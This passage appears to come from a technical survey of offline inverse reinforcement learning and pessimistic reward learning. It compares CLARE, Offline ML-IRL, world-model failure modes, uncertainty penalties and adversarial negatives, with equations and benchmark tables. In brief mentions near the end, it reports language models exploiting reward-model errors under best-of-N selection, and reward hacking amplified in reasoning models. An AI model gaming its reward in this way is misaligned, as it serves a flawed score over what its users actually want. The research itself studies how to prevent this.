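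At the other extreme, if no expert point is uncertain, then $N''=0$, all the weights are zero, and the method reduces to plain maximum-entropy IRL in the learned model. The medium data still train the model and provide starting states for rollouts, but they no longer raise any reward.

The weights also determine the rewards. *CLARE* penalises the squared reward, averaged over logged pairs and stored rollouts. Suppose half the samples are logged and half come from rollouts, and every pair has its own reward. In the first example, if no rollout visits the logged pairs, the reward is about 2.1 for trusted expert pairs, 0.125 for trusted medium pairs and 0 for uncertain pairs. Pairs that only rollouts visit have a reward of −1. Uncertain expert pairs therefore score the same as uncertain medium pairs, and until rollouts reach them, both score above pairs that only rollouts visit.

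If the current policy matched the target perfectly and supplied all the negatives, the rewards would be zero everywhere. The stored rollouts help prevent this because they keep the mistakes of earlier policies among the negatives. This matters if someone wants to reuse the reward after training.

### Results on simulated robots

Yue and colleagues tested *CLARE* on D4RL data from four simulated robots, with 10,000 state-action pairs per dataset and 7 random seeds. They compared it with behavioural cloning, IQ-Learn, AVRIL (which learns a policy and a distribution over rewards together), EDM (an energy-based imitation method) and MOMAX, a baseline of their own. In the table, "best rival" is the highest score among these five.

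| Robot | Expert data score | Expert only: *CLARE* / best rival | Expert and medium: *CLARE* / best rival | Expert and random: *CLARE* / best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 5,010 | 4,991 / 2,445 | 3,613 / 1,677 | 2,874 / 257 |
| Hopper | 3,603 | 2,605 / 2,854 | 2,135 / 2,050 | 1,892 / 524 |
| Ant | 5,173 | 3,940 / 1,798 | 3,879 / 2,146 | 1,960 / 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,749 | 4,975 / 3,751 | 4,889 / 2,958 | 1,114 / 124 |

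*CLARE* had the best score in 11 of the 12 settings. IQ-Learn scored higher on Hopper with expert data alone. Some of the baselines were weak. On Ant, AVRIL scored about 1,000 and EDM about −3,000 whichever dataset they used, so neither seems to have learned much from the data. Behavioural cloning scored 2,375 on HalfCheetah with half expert and half medium data but only 242 with expert data alone.

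With 10,000 expert pairs, *CLARE* came close to the expert's score only on Walker2d, and it reached 46% of the expert's score on HalfCheetah. The medium policy scores 4,668 on HalfCheetah and 3,969 on Ant. With the mix of expert and medium data, *CLARE* scored 5% higher than that policy on HalfCheetah and slightly lower on Ant.

More expert demonstrations closed most of the gap. With 50,000 medium pairs added, the HalfCheetah score rose from 5,207 with 10,000 expert pairs to 7,866 with 20,000 and 10,930 with 50,000. This fits the last term of the bound, which neither negatives nor weights can reduce.

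Diverse data helped only when its quality was reasonably good. Adding 5,000 medium pairs to 5,000 expert pairs raised the score on HalfCheetah from 1,714 to 4,889 and on Ant from 1,978 to 3,879. Adding random pairs instead left the scores on Ant and Hopper almost unchanged and lowered the score on HalfCheetah to 1,114.

Yue and colleagues tried values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the threshold $u$ and reported the best score for each setting. Picking the threshold this way requires running the finished policies in the environment, which a strictly offline learner can't do. It doesn't explain *CLARE*'s lead, though, because *CLARE* would have won the same 11 settings with the threshold fixed at 0.6. In some settings the threshold made a large difference. On Walker2d with random data, raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the score from 2,990 to 1,083. On HalfCheetah with random data, lowering it from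 0.6 to 0.4 cut the score from 1,119 to 453. Yue and colleagues say performance improves as $u$ decreases, but scores were higher at 0.6 than at 0.4 in 9 of the 12 settings.

*CLARE* also reports results with the weights removed, which reduces the method to maximum-entropy IRL in the learned dynamics model. This version performed worse and was less stable, so rollout negatives alone were not enough to produce the full method's scores.

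MOMAX used COMBO, the conservative value-learning method, in the policy step of maximum-entropy IRL. It scored no higher than 114 in any of the 12 settings, so conservative values evidently didn't make up for a poor reward. This may be partly because COMBO is sensitive to the size of its penalty relative to the rewards, and the rewards changed during training, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

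To test the reward on its own, Yue and colleagues used it to train a new policy with Soft Actor-Critic in the simulator that the dynamics model had approximated. The policy learned well and performed more stably than one trained on the true reward, which they attribute to the conservative reward penalising risky behaviour. This is a stronger test than running the original policy, because the new policy could reach simulator states that no rollout had visited. But the robots and their physics were the same as in the demonstrations.

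### When the model is wrong

The dynamics model determines which negatives the reward network is trained on. Suppose that in the corridor it wrongly predicts a wall to the left of cell 3. A policy trained in this model walks right even if the reward for cell 0 is 2, because the predicted wall blocks the way left. No rollout that starts on the expert's path reaches cell 0, so its reward stays at 2. The policy looks correct, but a policy retrained on this reward in the real corridor will walk left.

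A model can also predict success when the real action would fail. Suppose a robot's gripper misses a cup, but the model predicts that the cup rises anyway. The rest of the rollout then shows a successful lift, which is a false negative because the loss pushes its reward down. The real outcome, a cup knocked on its side, never appears among the negatives.

Current world models, large dynamics models that often predict video, make this error frequently. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations and ran them on a robot arm to find sequences that failed. A model fine-tuned only on successes predicted outcomes closer to success than to failure for 90% of these sequences. Fine-tuning on the altered sequences as well, with their true outcomes, reduced this to 33%. In *Beyond the Happy Path*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested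 five pretrained models on manipulation that goes wrong, such as a grasp that pushes or tips the object. The best model predicted the object's motion only 10.4% more accurately than a baseline that repeats the first frame, and two models did worse than the baseline.

Some errors produce states that can't exist. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and found three kinds of failure:

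- The model may misread the scene before predicting anything, for instance by giving an unfamiliar maze the walls of one from its training data.
- It may ignore the action and predict much the same future whatever the agent does.
- Its predictions may drift into impossible events, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

Each kind would affect a reward network differently. Negatives from the wrong maze provide little information about the right one. If the model ignores actions, a bad policy's rollouts look like ordinary logged behaviour, so the loss lowers the reward for ordinary states. Impossible states, like impossible perturbations, mostly waste samples.

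Hansen and Wang found these failures concentrated where the data were thin, which is also where an offline learner's most important negatives would be. *CLARE*'s weights don't filter out the failures, because they apply to logged pairs, while every simulated pair counts as a negative however uncertain the model is about it. The algorithm also never retrains the model, so the same errors can recur in every round and accumulate in the stored rollouts.

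Training a world model on failed trajectories can reduce its errors, even though a policy should not imitate them. In *Learning Visual Feature-Based World Models via Residual Latent Action* (2026), adding 8,000 failed trajectories of a block-pushing task to the training data lowered the success rate of behavioural cloning from 15.1% to 13.6%. Adding the same trajectories to a world model's training data raised the average success rate of a policy trained inside the model from 17.3% to 18.5%. This gain is small compared with the variation between runs, but the world model also predicted fewer false successes under noisy actions.

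The kind of failure matters too. Xu and colleagues found that, with the same number of failures, a model separated success from failure much better after training on altered demonstrations than on a policy's own failed attempts. The gap between the values it predicted for the two outcomes was 0.124 with altered demonstrations and 0.014 with failed attempts. The altered sequences start exactly like successful ones, so they show what a different action would have done in the same situation. This may help explain why random data did so little for *CLARE*, since a random policy seldom reaches the states where an expert acts.

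### How long the rollouts should be

Prediction errors grow with the length of a rollout. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) reports this for a robot that learned to push a block. The error in the predicted reward rose from 7% of the reward's spread within an episode at one step ahead to 43% at seven steps ahead. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a method for simulated driving, did best with short rollouts, and performance fell when they were even shorter or longer.

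*CLARE* stops its rollouts after five steps, whereas its theorems assume rollouts that start where episodes start and continue indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theoretical occupancy measure puts only about 5% of its weight on the first five steps. *CLARE* partly compensates by starting its rollouts from logged states, which lie all along the recorded trajectories. One negative in five therefore pairs a logged state with an action chosen by the policy, and that state contains no model error.

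Short rollouts cause a problem at states that a rollout can reach only on its last step, which Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Training uses the value of such a state to update the value of the state before it, but never updates the state's own value, because no rollout continues from there. If the network overestimates that value, the policy learns to move towards the state, and the error spreads to the values of earlier states.

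Sims and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. Existing methods penalise the model's uncertainty, so without any uncertainty their penalties vanished and the methods all became the same procedure. That procedure failed completely in most of the test environments, even though the true dynamics should have improved its performance. Estimated values grew without limit while the sampled rewards stayed below 10. In a simple test environment, correcting only the values of the edge states solved the problem.

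These experiments used known rewards and did not include *CLARE*, but its policy step has the same structure. Reward learning makes the problem worse because the edge state also receives no negative. Suppose the log covers cells 3 to 6 of the corridor, the model is perfect, and rollouts last three steps. A rollout that walks left from cell 3 records actions in cells 3, 2 and 1 and ends when it reaches cell 0. The agent never acts in cell 0, so that cell's reward and value are never trained. A fourth step would produce a negative there. A better dynamics model would not help, though the term that keeps *CLARE*'s policy close to logged actions may limit the damage.

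### Newer methods

*OffSim* (Ahn, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a model-based offline IRL method, builds a simulator from logged data. An extension for multiple datasets adds a reward term to encourage exploration, whereas *CLARE* uses its weights to restrain exploration.

*DreamFormer* (2026) trains a robot policy inside a world model without learning from negatives at all. It compares the model's internal representation of the agent's state, $s^\pi$, with that of an expert state, $s^E$, and pays

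$$r=\frac{s^E\cdot s^\pi}{\max(\lVert s^E\rVert,\lVert s^\pi\rVert)^2}.$$

The reward is 1 when the two vectors are identical and lower otherwise. If they point in the same direction but one is half as long, the reward is 0.5. An unfamiliar state therefore can't score higher than a match with the expert, a guarantee that negatives are meant to approximate. But the formula needs an expert state for each comparison, so it can't score a new situation by itself. Errors in the model also affect the reward. If the model represents a failed grasp like a successful one, the failed grasp will earn nearly the full reward.

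The clearest recent use of rollout negatives is in imitation learning with some access to the real environment. *Efficient Imitation Learning with Conservative World Models* (Kolev, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) introduced CMIL, and *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended it as RECON. Both methods train a classifier to tell expert data from the policy's rollouts in a world model. The reward is the classifier's output minus a penalty for the world model's uncertainty.

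A cautious policy avoids states where the model is uncertain, so it never collects the data that would correct the model there. RECON adds a second policy that explores for 150 of the 500 steps in each episode. It seeks states where the model is uncertain but from which the main policy could still return to expert-like behaviour. Both methods optimise their main policies for the same objective, so comparing them mostly shows the effect of better training data for the model.

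Chen and colleagues ran three seeds per task. RECON raised the return on a walking robot from 421 to 594, success at closing a tap from 30% to 70%, and success in one maze from 41% to 100%. The error of 15-step predictions along expert trajectories fell by 17%, 7% and 38% on these tasks. On a hammering task and a second maze, the error did not fall, and success rose by only 2.5 and 5 percentage points. On a handle-pressing task, success fell from 75% to 70% even though the error fell by 24%. An offline learner can't collect the missing transitions, so it has to rely on whatever recoveries and mistakes its diverse data contain.

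## Penalising uncertainty instead of training on negatives

An offline learner can also leave the learned reward unchanged and make the policy cautious. When planning, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the data or the dynamics model is uncertain. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual form of pessimism in offline reinforcement learning. The drawback is that the policy avoids poorly covered regions even when they are good.

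*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) shows that many offline methods without a dynamics model behave as if every state-action pair outside the dataset had the lowest possible reward. Negative sampling would have the same effect if the sampler could produce all those pairs. An uncertainty penalty can lower the reward of all of them with one formula, but only if the formula distinguishes them from pairs in the dataset.

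### Offline ML-IRL

Zeng and colleagues apply this idea in Offline ML-IRL, where ML stands for maximum likelihood. They look for the reward whose best policy makes the expert's recorded actions as likely as possible:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi^E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$ is itself the solution of a second problem, inside the learned dynamics model $\hat T$:

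$$\pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi,\hat T)}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r_\theta(s_t,a_t)+U(s_t,a_t)+H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big].$$

The penalty $U$ is a negative number whose magnitude grows with the model's uncertainty. One choice is minus the largest covariance that any network in an ensemble predicts. *CLARE* uses the same measure to weight logged pairs, but here it applies to every pair the policy visits in the model, including simulated ones.

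The inner problem has a softmax solution, so $\log\pi_\theta$ equals $Q_\theta-V_\theta$ at each step. When these differences are added up along the expert's path, most of the values cancel. Apart from an error caused by the model's mistakes, this leaves

$$\hat L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi^E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t(r_\theta+U)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V_\theta(s_0)],$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla\hat L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi^E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi_\theta,\hat T)}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\nabla r_\theta\Big].$$

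Offline ML-IRL still trains its reward on negatives. As in maximum-entropy IRL, it raises the reward on expert data and lowers it on negatives, which here are model rollouts. The uncertainty penalty adds no term to the reward gradient, but it influences which states and actions the rollouts visit.

In each round, the policy trains for 20 simulated episodes with MOPO, an offline reinforcement learning method that uses such a penalty. The reward network then takes one gradient step, based on a sampled expert trajectory and a simulated one.

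### A guarantee about the expert's states

Zeng and colleagues bound the error that the model introduces into the likelihood:

$$|L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta)|\le\frac{\gamma C_v}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho^E}\big[\lVert T-\hat T\rVert_1\big],\qquad C_v=\frac{C_r+C_u+\log|\mathcal A|}{1-\gamma}.$$

$C_r$ and $C_u$ bound the reward and the penalty, and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. The model error is averaged over the state-action pairs the expert visits, so the model needs to be accurate only there. *CLARE*'s bound instead averages the model error over the learned policy's visits. In a finite problem, the number of transitions Offline ML-IRL needs grows with the number of expert-visited pairs times the number of expert-visited states, and halving the error takes four times as much data.

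If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, every point where the gradient of $\hat L$ vanishes is a global maximum. If the expert is also optimal for some reward in this class and there is enough data, the learned policy's action probabilities are close to the expert's, on average over the states the expert visits.

The constants in the bound are large. With $\gamma=0.99$, four actions, and rewards and penalties of at most 1, an average model error of 0.002 is enough for the bound to allow a policy that predicts the expert's actions barely better than random guessing. The penalty enters only through $C_u$, which loosens the bound, so the theorem doesn't explain why a penalty helps.

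It also does not constrain the reward in states the expert never visits. In the corridor, the demonstrations alone satisfy the coverage condition. If the model predicts a wall to the left of cell 3, the reward in cell 0 can take any value without changing the likelihood.

### Why the penalty has to stay attached

Suppose the model predicts every step in the corridor correctly but is uncertain about moves that no demonstration contains, and cell 0 has its mistaken reward of 2. A penalty of 1 for each uncertain step lowers the return of walking left from cell 3 by a total of 10, from 14.58 to 4.58. Walking right still earns 7.29, so the policy goes right. Only an occasional random rollout then reaches cell 0, so its reward stays near 2 for a long time. If someone later optimises this reward without the penalty, the new policy walks left.

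If the log also contained random walks through all seven cells, the model would be confident everywhere and the penalty would be close to zero. The policy would then walk left in its rollouts, and the reward update would lower the reward in cell 0. Negatives therefore correct the reward where the model is confident. The penalty keeps the policy away from places where the model is uncertain, so the reward there remains largely uncorrected.

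The penalty can raise the learned reward. The likelihood depends on $r_\theta$ and $U$ only through their sum, so a fully flexible reward could cancel the penalty by rising by the same amount. This can begin on the expert's own path. If the model is uncertain about a stretch of it, the penalised policy visits that stretch less often than the expert did, and the update raises the reward there. Limits on the reward's size, the smoothness of the network and short training restrict this effect. But to the extent that it happens, removing the penalty leaves a reward that is too high where the model was uncertain.

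Zeng and colleagues tested whether a learned reward carries over to other data. They trained it with one dataset, used it to label the transitions in another, and ran MOPO on the labelled data. Performance was similar to that with a new reward learned on the second dataset. But MOPO applies its own uncertainty penalty, so the test does not show how the reward behaves without one. Yue and colleagues tested *CLARE*'s reward without such a penalty.

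### The comparison with *CLARE*

Zeng and colleagues compared the two methods on D4RL data, using 5,000 expert transitions and 6 random seeds. They trained the dynamics models on much larger logs. The medium log contains a million transitions from a partly trained policy, the medium-replay log contains all the transitions collected while training a policy to a set level of performance, and the medium-expert log combines medium and expert transitions.

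| Robot | Expert | Behavioural cloning | Medium: Offline ML-IRL / *CLARE* | Medium-replay: Offline ML-IRL / *CLARE* | Medium-expert: Offline ML-IRL / *CLARE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 12,175 | 4,472 | 7,641 / 841 | 9,237 / 437 | 11,231 / 623 |
| Walker2d | 5,384 | 2,329 | 3,989 / 237 | 3,995 / 292 | 4,201 / 960 |
| Hopper | 3,512 | 2,801 | 2,453 / 3,015 | 3,046 / 2,888 | 3,347 / 3,350 |

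Offline ML-IRL did much better than the other method on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and about the same on Hopper. It also needed few demonstrations, and still scored 10,812 on HalfCheetah with the medium-expert log and a single expert trajectory of 1,000 transitions.

Zeng and colleagues attribute *CLARE*'s low scores to its goal of matching a mixture of expert and logged behaviour. They argue that when demonstrations are few and most of the log comes from a poor policy, matching the mixture means imitating that policy. They add that matching visits inside an inaccurate model doesn't guarantee a good reward.

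*CLARE*'s weights make the first explanation plausible for some of the logs. When the log is 200 times as large as the expert data, nearly all the points that *CLARE* classifies as certain come from the log. The log's share of the target then roughly equals the fraction of expert points that *CLARE* classifies as uncertain. Zeng and colleagues trained the dynamics models on the log alone, so with medium data the models may have had high uncertainty on much of the expert's behaviour.

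But imitating medium data should not lead to scores this low. Yue and colleagues report that the medium data scores 4,668 on HalfCheetah and 3,496 on Walker2d, several times what *CLARE* achieved in the rerun. Imitating the medium-expert data should work even better, since it contains expert behaviour. A training failure or an unsuitable setting seems at least as likely to explain the low scores.

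*CLARE* had scored far higher on both robots in its original experiments with equal amounts of expert and medium data. In those experiments, the dynamics model learned from both kinds of data, and Yue and colleagues tuned the uncertainty threshold for each task. Zeng and colleagues point to *CLARE*'s public code but give no threshold for the rerun, while they used settings for MOPO that an earlier study had carefully tuned.

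In the rerun, doubling the demonstrations to 10,000 raised *CLARE*'s score with the medium-expert log from 960 to 3,246 on Walker2d and from 623 to 2,021 on HalfCheetah. For the other two HalfCheetah logs, the published means and standard deviations are identical at 5,000 and 10,000 demonstrations. One set of results was probably copied from the other, so these entries can't show whether more demonstrations helped.

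The results of penalised methods can also vary a great deal between implementations. *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reran MOPO with the true rewards. On medium HalfCheetah data, MOPO's normalised score was 57.5, with a standard deviation of 39.4, compared with the published 72.4. On medium-expert data, it scored 104.4, above the published 83.6.

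Later papers do not settle the matter. *Offline Imitation Learning with Model-based Reverse Augmentation* (2024) reran *CLARE* but replaced its policy training with implicit Q-learning, which avoids evaluating unlogged actions, so it tested a different algorithm. In 2024, *CLARE*'s first author proposed a method that learns no reward and instead imitates logged actions that lead back to states the expert visited. In *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) report that it beat existing methods, including Offline ML-IRL, on 20 of 21 benchmarks. They describe reward learning with a world model as unstable, sensitive to its settings and hard to scale, a criticism that applies to both *CLARE* and its rival.

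### Pessimism in the dynamics or the values

The penalty is not the only place to put pessimism. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put it in the dynamics model. They estimate the reward together with the expert's own beliefs about how the environment works, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\hat\pi(a\mid s;\theta)+\lambda\log\hat T_\theta(s'\mid s,a)\big].$$

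A large $\lambda$ expresses the assumption that the expert understands the environment well, and it keeps the model accurate on the logged transitions. Elsewhere, training changes the model so that the learner's policy does badly. The policy therefore plans against nearly the worst dynamics that fit the data, without a separate penalty.

In a five-by-five grid where only one corner was rewarding, the usual approach of fitting the dynamics model before the reward placed 39% of the estimated reward distribution on that corner and its two neighbours. Joint estimation with $\lambda=0.5$ placed 91% there. With $\lambda=0.001$ the share fell back to 39%, and the model predicted impossible diagonal moves towards the goal. The algorithm had fitted the expert's choices partly by making the dynamics falsely optimistic.

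At least one of Wei and colleagues' two algorithms beat the baselines in 6 of 9 settings on the robot benchmarks. They took their scores for *CLARE* and Offline ML-IRL from Zeng and colleagues, so these results don't independently test how those two methods compare. Worst-case dynamics can also leave rewards far from the data uncorrected, because they discourage the policy from producing negatives there.

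*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues for pessimistic values instead of a pessimistic reward. Its example is a binary tree in which the expert always turns left. In every round, the reward may be wrongly high at a random leaf, and an ordinary learner might have to search the whole tree to find it, which means about a million leaves at a depth of 20. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm gives a low value to right turns because they are absent from its data, so its policy follows the expert from the start.

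The resulting method, HyIRL, runs such an algorithm inside IRL but still collects real rollouts in every round and uses them as negatives, so it is not fully offline. With CQL as that algorithm, it stably reached 90% of the expert's performance in 99 rounds on Hopper and 107 on Walker2d, compared with 148 and 597 for Soft Actor-Critic. Some combinations were slower, such as implicit Q-learning on HalfCheetah, which took 180 rounds compared with 92 for Soft Actor-Critic.

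MOMAX, the baseline that Yue and colleagues built for *CLARE*, also used conservative values inside IRL, but it used simulated rollouts and failed on every task. The contrast suggests that real negatives matter, although the two studies used different algorithms and data.

### Prediction error as a reward

An uncertainty estimate can also replace the learned reward altogether. Chaudhary and Behera (2025), in *From Novelty to Imitation*, do this in a method called ReLOAD. It starts with a neural network $f$ whose random weights never change. A second network $g$ learns to reproduce the output of $f$ on expert transitions $x=(s,s')$, and the reward is minus its error:

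$$r(x)=-\lVert f(x)-g(x)\rVert^2.$$

ReLOAD uses this reward to label a log, and an offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the labelled data. Chaudhary and Behera report D4RL results competitive with those of methods that use the true rewards. The approach requires no negatives, dynamics model or expert actions. Its reward also cannot exceed zero, even for strange transitions, which is a safeguard that ordinary reward networks lack.

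However, an unfamiliar transition can score as high as an expert one. If both networks were linear and the expert data spanned the input space, training would make $g$ equal to $f$ everywhere, and every transition would get the same reward. The method therefore depends on $g$ failing to match $f$ on transitions unlike the expert's.

The theorem Chaudhary and Behera offer in support doesn't prove this. It assumes that some set of unfamiliar transitions has a higher average error than the expert data, and concludes that the broader dataset does too. But suppose the expert data have an average error of 1, a tenth of the unfamiliar transitions have an error of 2, and the rest have none. The assumption holds, but all the unfamiliar transitions together have an average error of only 0.2.

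Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a similar error from an existing reward. Their setting is best-of-$N$ selection, in which a language model writes $N$ answers to a question and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As $N$ grows, the selection increasingly finds answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Their method, called caution, trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. It then selects the answer with the highest value of

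$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

where $T$ gives the true features and $P$ the predicted ones.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, selecting answers by the reward model alone gave 79.3% accuracy at the best $N$ but only 71.5% with 512 answers. Adding caution raised these figures to 82.6% and 81.1%. The choice of features also affected accuracy. In a separate comparison, weighting the error at 0.8 gave 81.0% accuracy with 512 answers, compared with 74.9% when the target was a random network like ReLOAD's.

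Yu and colleagues also tried the predictor on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, without retraining it. With 512 answers to choose from, the reward model alone scored 1.7%, and the reward model combined with the predictor scored 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error scored 22.1%, so the penalty had offset only part of the reward model's mistakes.

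### What a later user receives

*CLARE* and Offline ML-IRL train much the same components: an ensemble of dynamics models, a reward network and a policy. The main practical difference is in reusing the reward. *CLARE*'s conservatism is built into the reward network, but only in the regions its negatives covered. With Offline ML-IRL, the user also needs the original ensemble and the penalty weight, and has to keep the reward on its original scale, since multiplying the reward by ten would make the penalty ten times weaker relative to it.

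Even the complete package may not suit a new environment, because the penalty measures how poorly the old model predicted the old environment. A user with an accurate simulator has little model error to guard against but still needs to know where the reward is unreliable, and model uncertainty is only a rough guide to that. If the log covers a region well but the expert never went there, model uncertainty and the penalty are both small, even if too few rollouts have corrected the reward there.

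Passing on only the policy has drawbacks too. In *OLLIE*, Yue and colleagues took policies from several offline methods, including Offline ML-IRL, and continued training them online with a new classifier as the reward. Performance fell at first because the untrained classifier gave arbitrary scores. Training the classifier on more than 100 trajectories beforehand fixed this. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports a more serious problem in language models trained for reasoning, where conservative offline training amplified reward hacking during later online training.

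Both designs also depend on the uncertainty estimate, but its errors affect them differently. If the estimate is too high on part of the expert's path, *CLARE* removes those points from its target, so their reward ends up too low. Offline ML-IRL instead tends to raise their reward to offset the penalty, so the reward is too high once the penalty is gone.

If the uncertainty estimate is too low in an unfamiliar region, Offline ML-IRL can partly recover, because the policy's rollouts in the model enter that region and become negatives there. This corrects the reward only if the model predicts the right states, which is doubtful in an unfamiliar region. ReLOAD and caution have no such correction. They treat an unfamiliar transition or answer as typical if its prediction error is small, and a larger search is more likely to find one like this.

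A pessimistic method can have no basis for choosing an answer even when its account of the uncertainty is correct. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a case in which pessimism assigns zero to both available answers and so cannot return a good one. The method scores each answer by the lowest value that any reward consistent with the data gives it. If one such reward gives a positive value only to answer A and another only to answer B, both answers score zero, the same as an answer that gets zero from every reward.

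## Negatives from the policy and from adversarial search

An optimiser can exploit only the errors it finds, so using it to choose the negatives can save computation. Suppose a reward network overrates one action in 10,000 by 10 units and scores all the others equally. A thousand uniformly random negatives have less than a 10% chance of including the overrated action. A softmax policy trained on this reward takes it 69% of the time, so a handful of the policy's own actions will almost certainly include it. Once training has cut the error to 5 units, the overrated action makes up only 1.5% of the policy's samples.

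The simplest approach is to draw actions from the policy at logged states, which needs no dynamics model. In the corridor, this would lower the reward for stepping left from cell 3. But there would be no samples in cell 0 to correct the mistaken reward of 2 there, so the agent would still walk left unless the reward for that first step fell below −7.29. Whole trajectories would reach cell 0, but generating them offline requires a dynamics model.

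Some problems do not require this choice. If the task is to pick one molecule to synthesise, it ends after one action, so sampled actions are enough. Writing text takes many steps, but each new state is just the text so far plus the next word, so a language model can produce whole trajectories without a learned dynamics model.

### Gradient ascent from logged designs

Conservative objective models are the clearest case of training on negatives from an optimiser. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) introduced them for problems with labelled data, where each logged design $x$, such as a protein sequence, has a measured score $y$. Beckham and Pal reinterpreted them as energy-based models.

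Each training step starts from a logged design and takes 50 steps of gradient ascent on the network's current prediction $f$. The end point becomes a negative. Writing $\mu$ for the distribution of these end points and $D$ for the dataset, the loss is

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big].$$

This is the CQL loss with designs in place of actions and measured scores in place of Bellman targets.

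The right value of $\alpha$ depends on the size of the scores, and an offline learner can't tune it by testing designs. Trabucco and colleagues therefore replace it with a constraint:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f(x)]\le\tau.$$

Training raises $\alpha$ while the gap exceeds $\tau$ and lowers $\alpha$ otherwise. They first rescale the scores to a standard deviation of 1, so one value of $\tau$ can serve many tasks. They use 0.5 for continuous designs and 2 for discrete ones. They report that larger values made the search more stable, which is puzzling because a larger $\tau$ loosens the constraint.

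The value of $\tau$ is meaningful because the labels are measured scores, which fix the scale of $f$, whereas a reward learned from demonstrations has no fixed scale.

The final search for a better design starts from the best logged one and also takes 50 steps. A longer search could leave the region where training lowered the predictions.

Trabucco and colleagues prove that, for a large enough $\alpha$, the network's average prediction for the designs the search finds is no higher than their average true score. The proof assumes that the true score and the network's predictions change at a limited rate, that the network behaves almost linearly during training, and that the search is noisy enough to reach any design. Because the result covers only averages, an individual design can still be overrated. The final search also starts from one particular design, which adds an error that grows with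 its distance from the training negatives.

The constraint doesn't ensure that $\alpha$ is large enough for this result. Suppose the logged designs have an average score of 0 and the search finds designs whose true average is −1. A network that predicts 0.5 for them satisfies the constraint with $\tau=0.5$ but overrates them by 1.5.

Trabucco and colleagues tested conservative objective models on seven tasks, including protein sequences, superconductors and robot bodies. Each method proposed 128 designs, and only the best one counted. Conservative objective models came first, or within one standard deviation of first, on four tasks. Their normalised average was 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next best method, gradient ascent on the average of several ordinary networks. With a single ordinary network, the best of 128 proposed bodies for a four-legged robot scored 0.293, although the dataset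 contained one that scored 0.565.

The lead was much smaller at the median of the 128 designs, where conservative objective models averaged 0.590 and the next best method averaged 0.574. On superconductors, ordinary gradient ascent had a higher median than conservative objective models, 0.476 compared with 0.386. In that task, conservatism seems to have kept the search from improvements that the ordinary network predicted correctly.

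### Best-of-$n$ sampling as the adversary

Gradient ascent doesn't work directly on text, because words can't change by small amounts. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler search in a method called PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning). PET is for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of language-model outputs rather than from expert demonstrations.

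The method starts with an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it on the objective

$$\min_r\max_{\pi}\;\big(V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)+\beta\,L_D(r).$$

$V_r(\pi)$ is the average reward that the reward model $r$ gives to answers from the policy $\pi$, and $L_D(r)$ is the error of $r$ in predicting the recorded preferences. The policy $\pi$ is the adversary and is trained to find answers that score highly, while the reward model is trained to give those answers low scores without contradicting the preferences.

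Adversarial training is often unstable because the policy has to keep learning against a changing reward. Xu and colleagues avoid training a policy at this stage by restricting the adversary to best-of-$n$ sampling from a fixed language model. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest reward $r$ solves the inner maximization. Each update samples 64 answers to a prompt, lowers the reward of the top one, raises the reward of an answer from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and fits $r$ to the preferences.

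The reference policy is a language model trained to imitate the answers in the dataset. Without it, the network could keep reducing the objective by lowering every reward equally, because predicted preferences depend only on differences between rewards.

PET's theorem compares the best-of-$n$ policy for the learned reward, $\hat\pi$, with any other best-of-$n$ policy $\pi$. If the true reward $r^*$ is one the network can represent, all rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, and $\beta$ has a suitable value, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

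$$V_{r^*}(\pi)-V_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\le\frac{(1+e^{R})^2(C^2+1)}{4}\sqrt{\frac{6\log(N_\epsilon/\delta)}{N}}.$$

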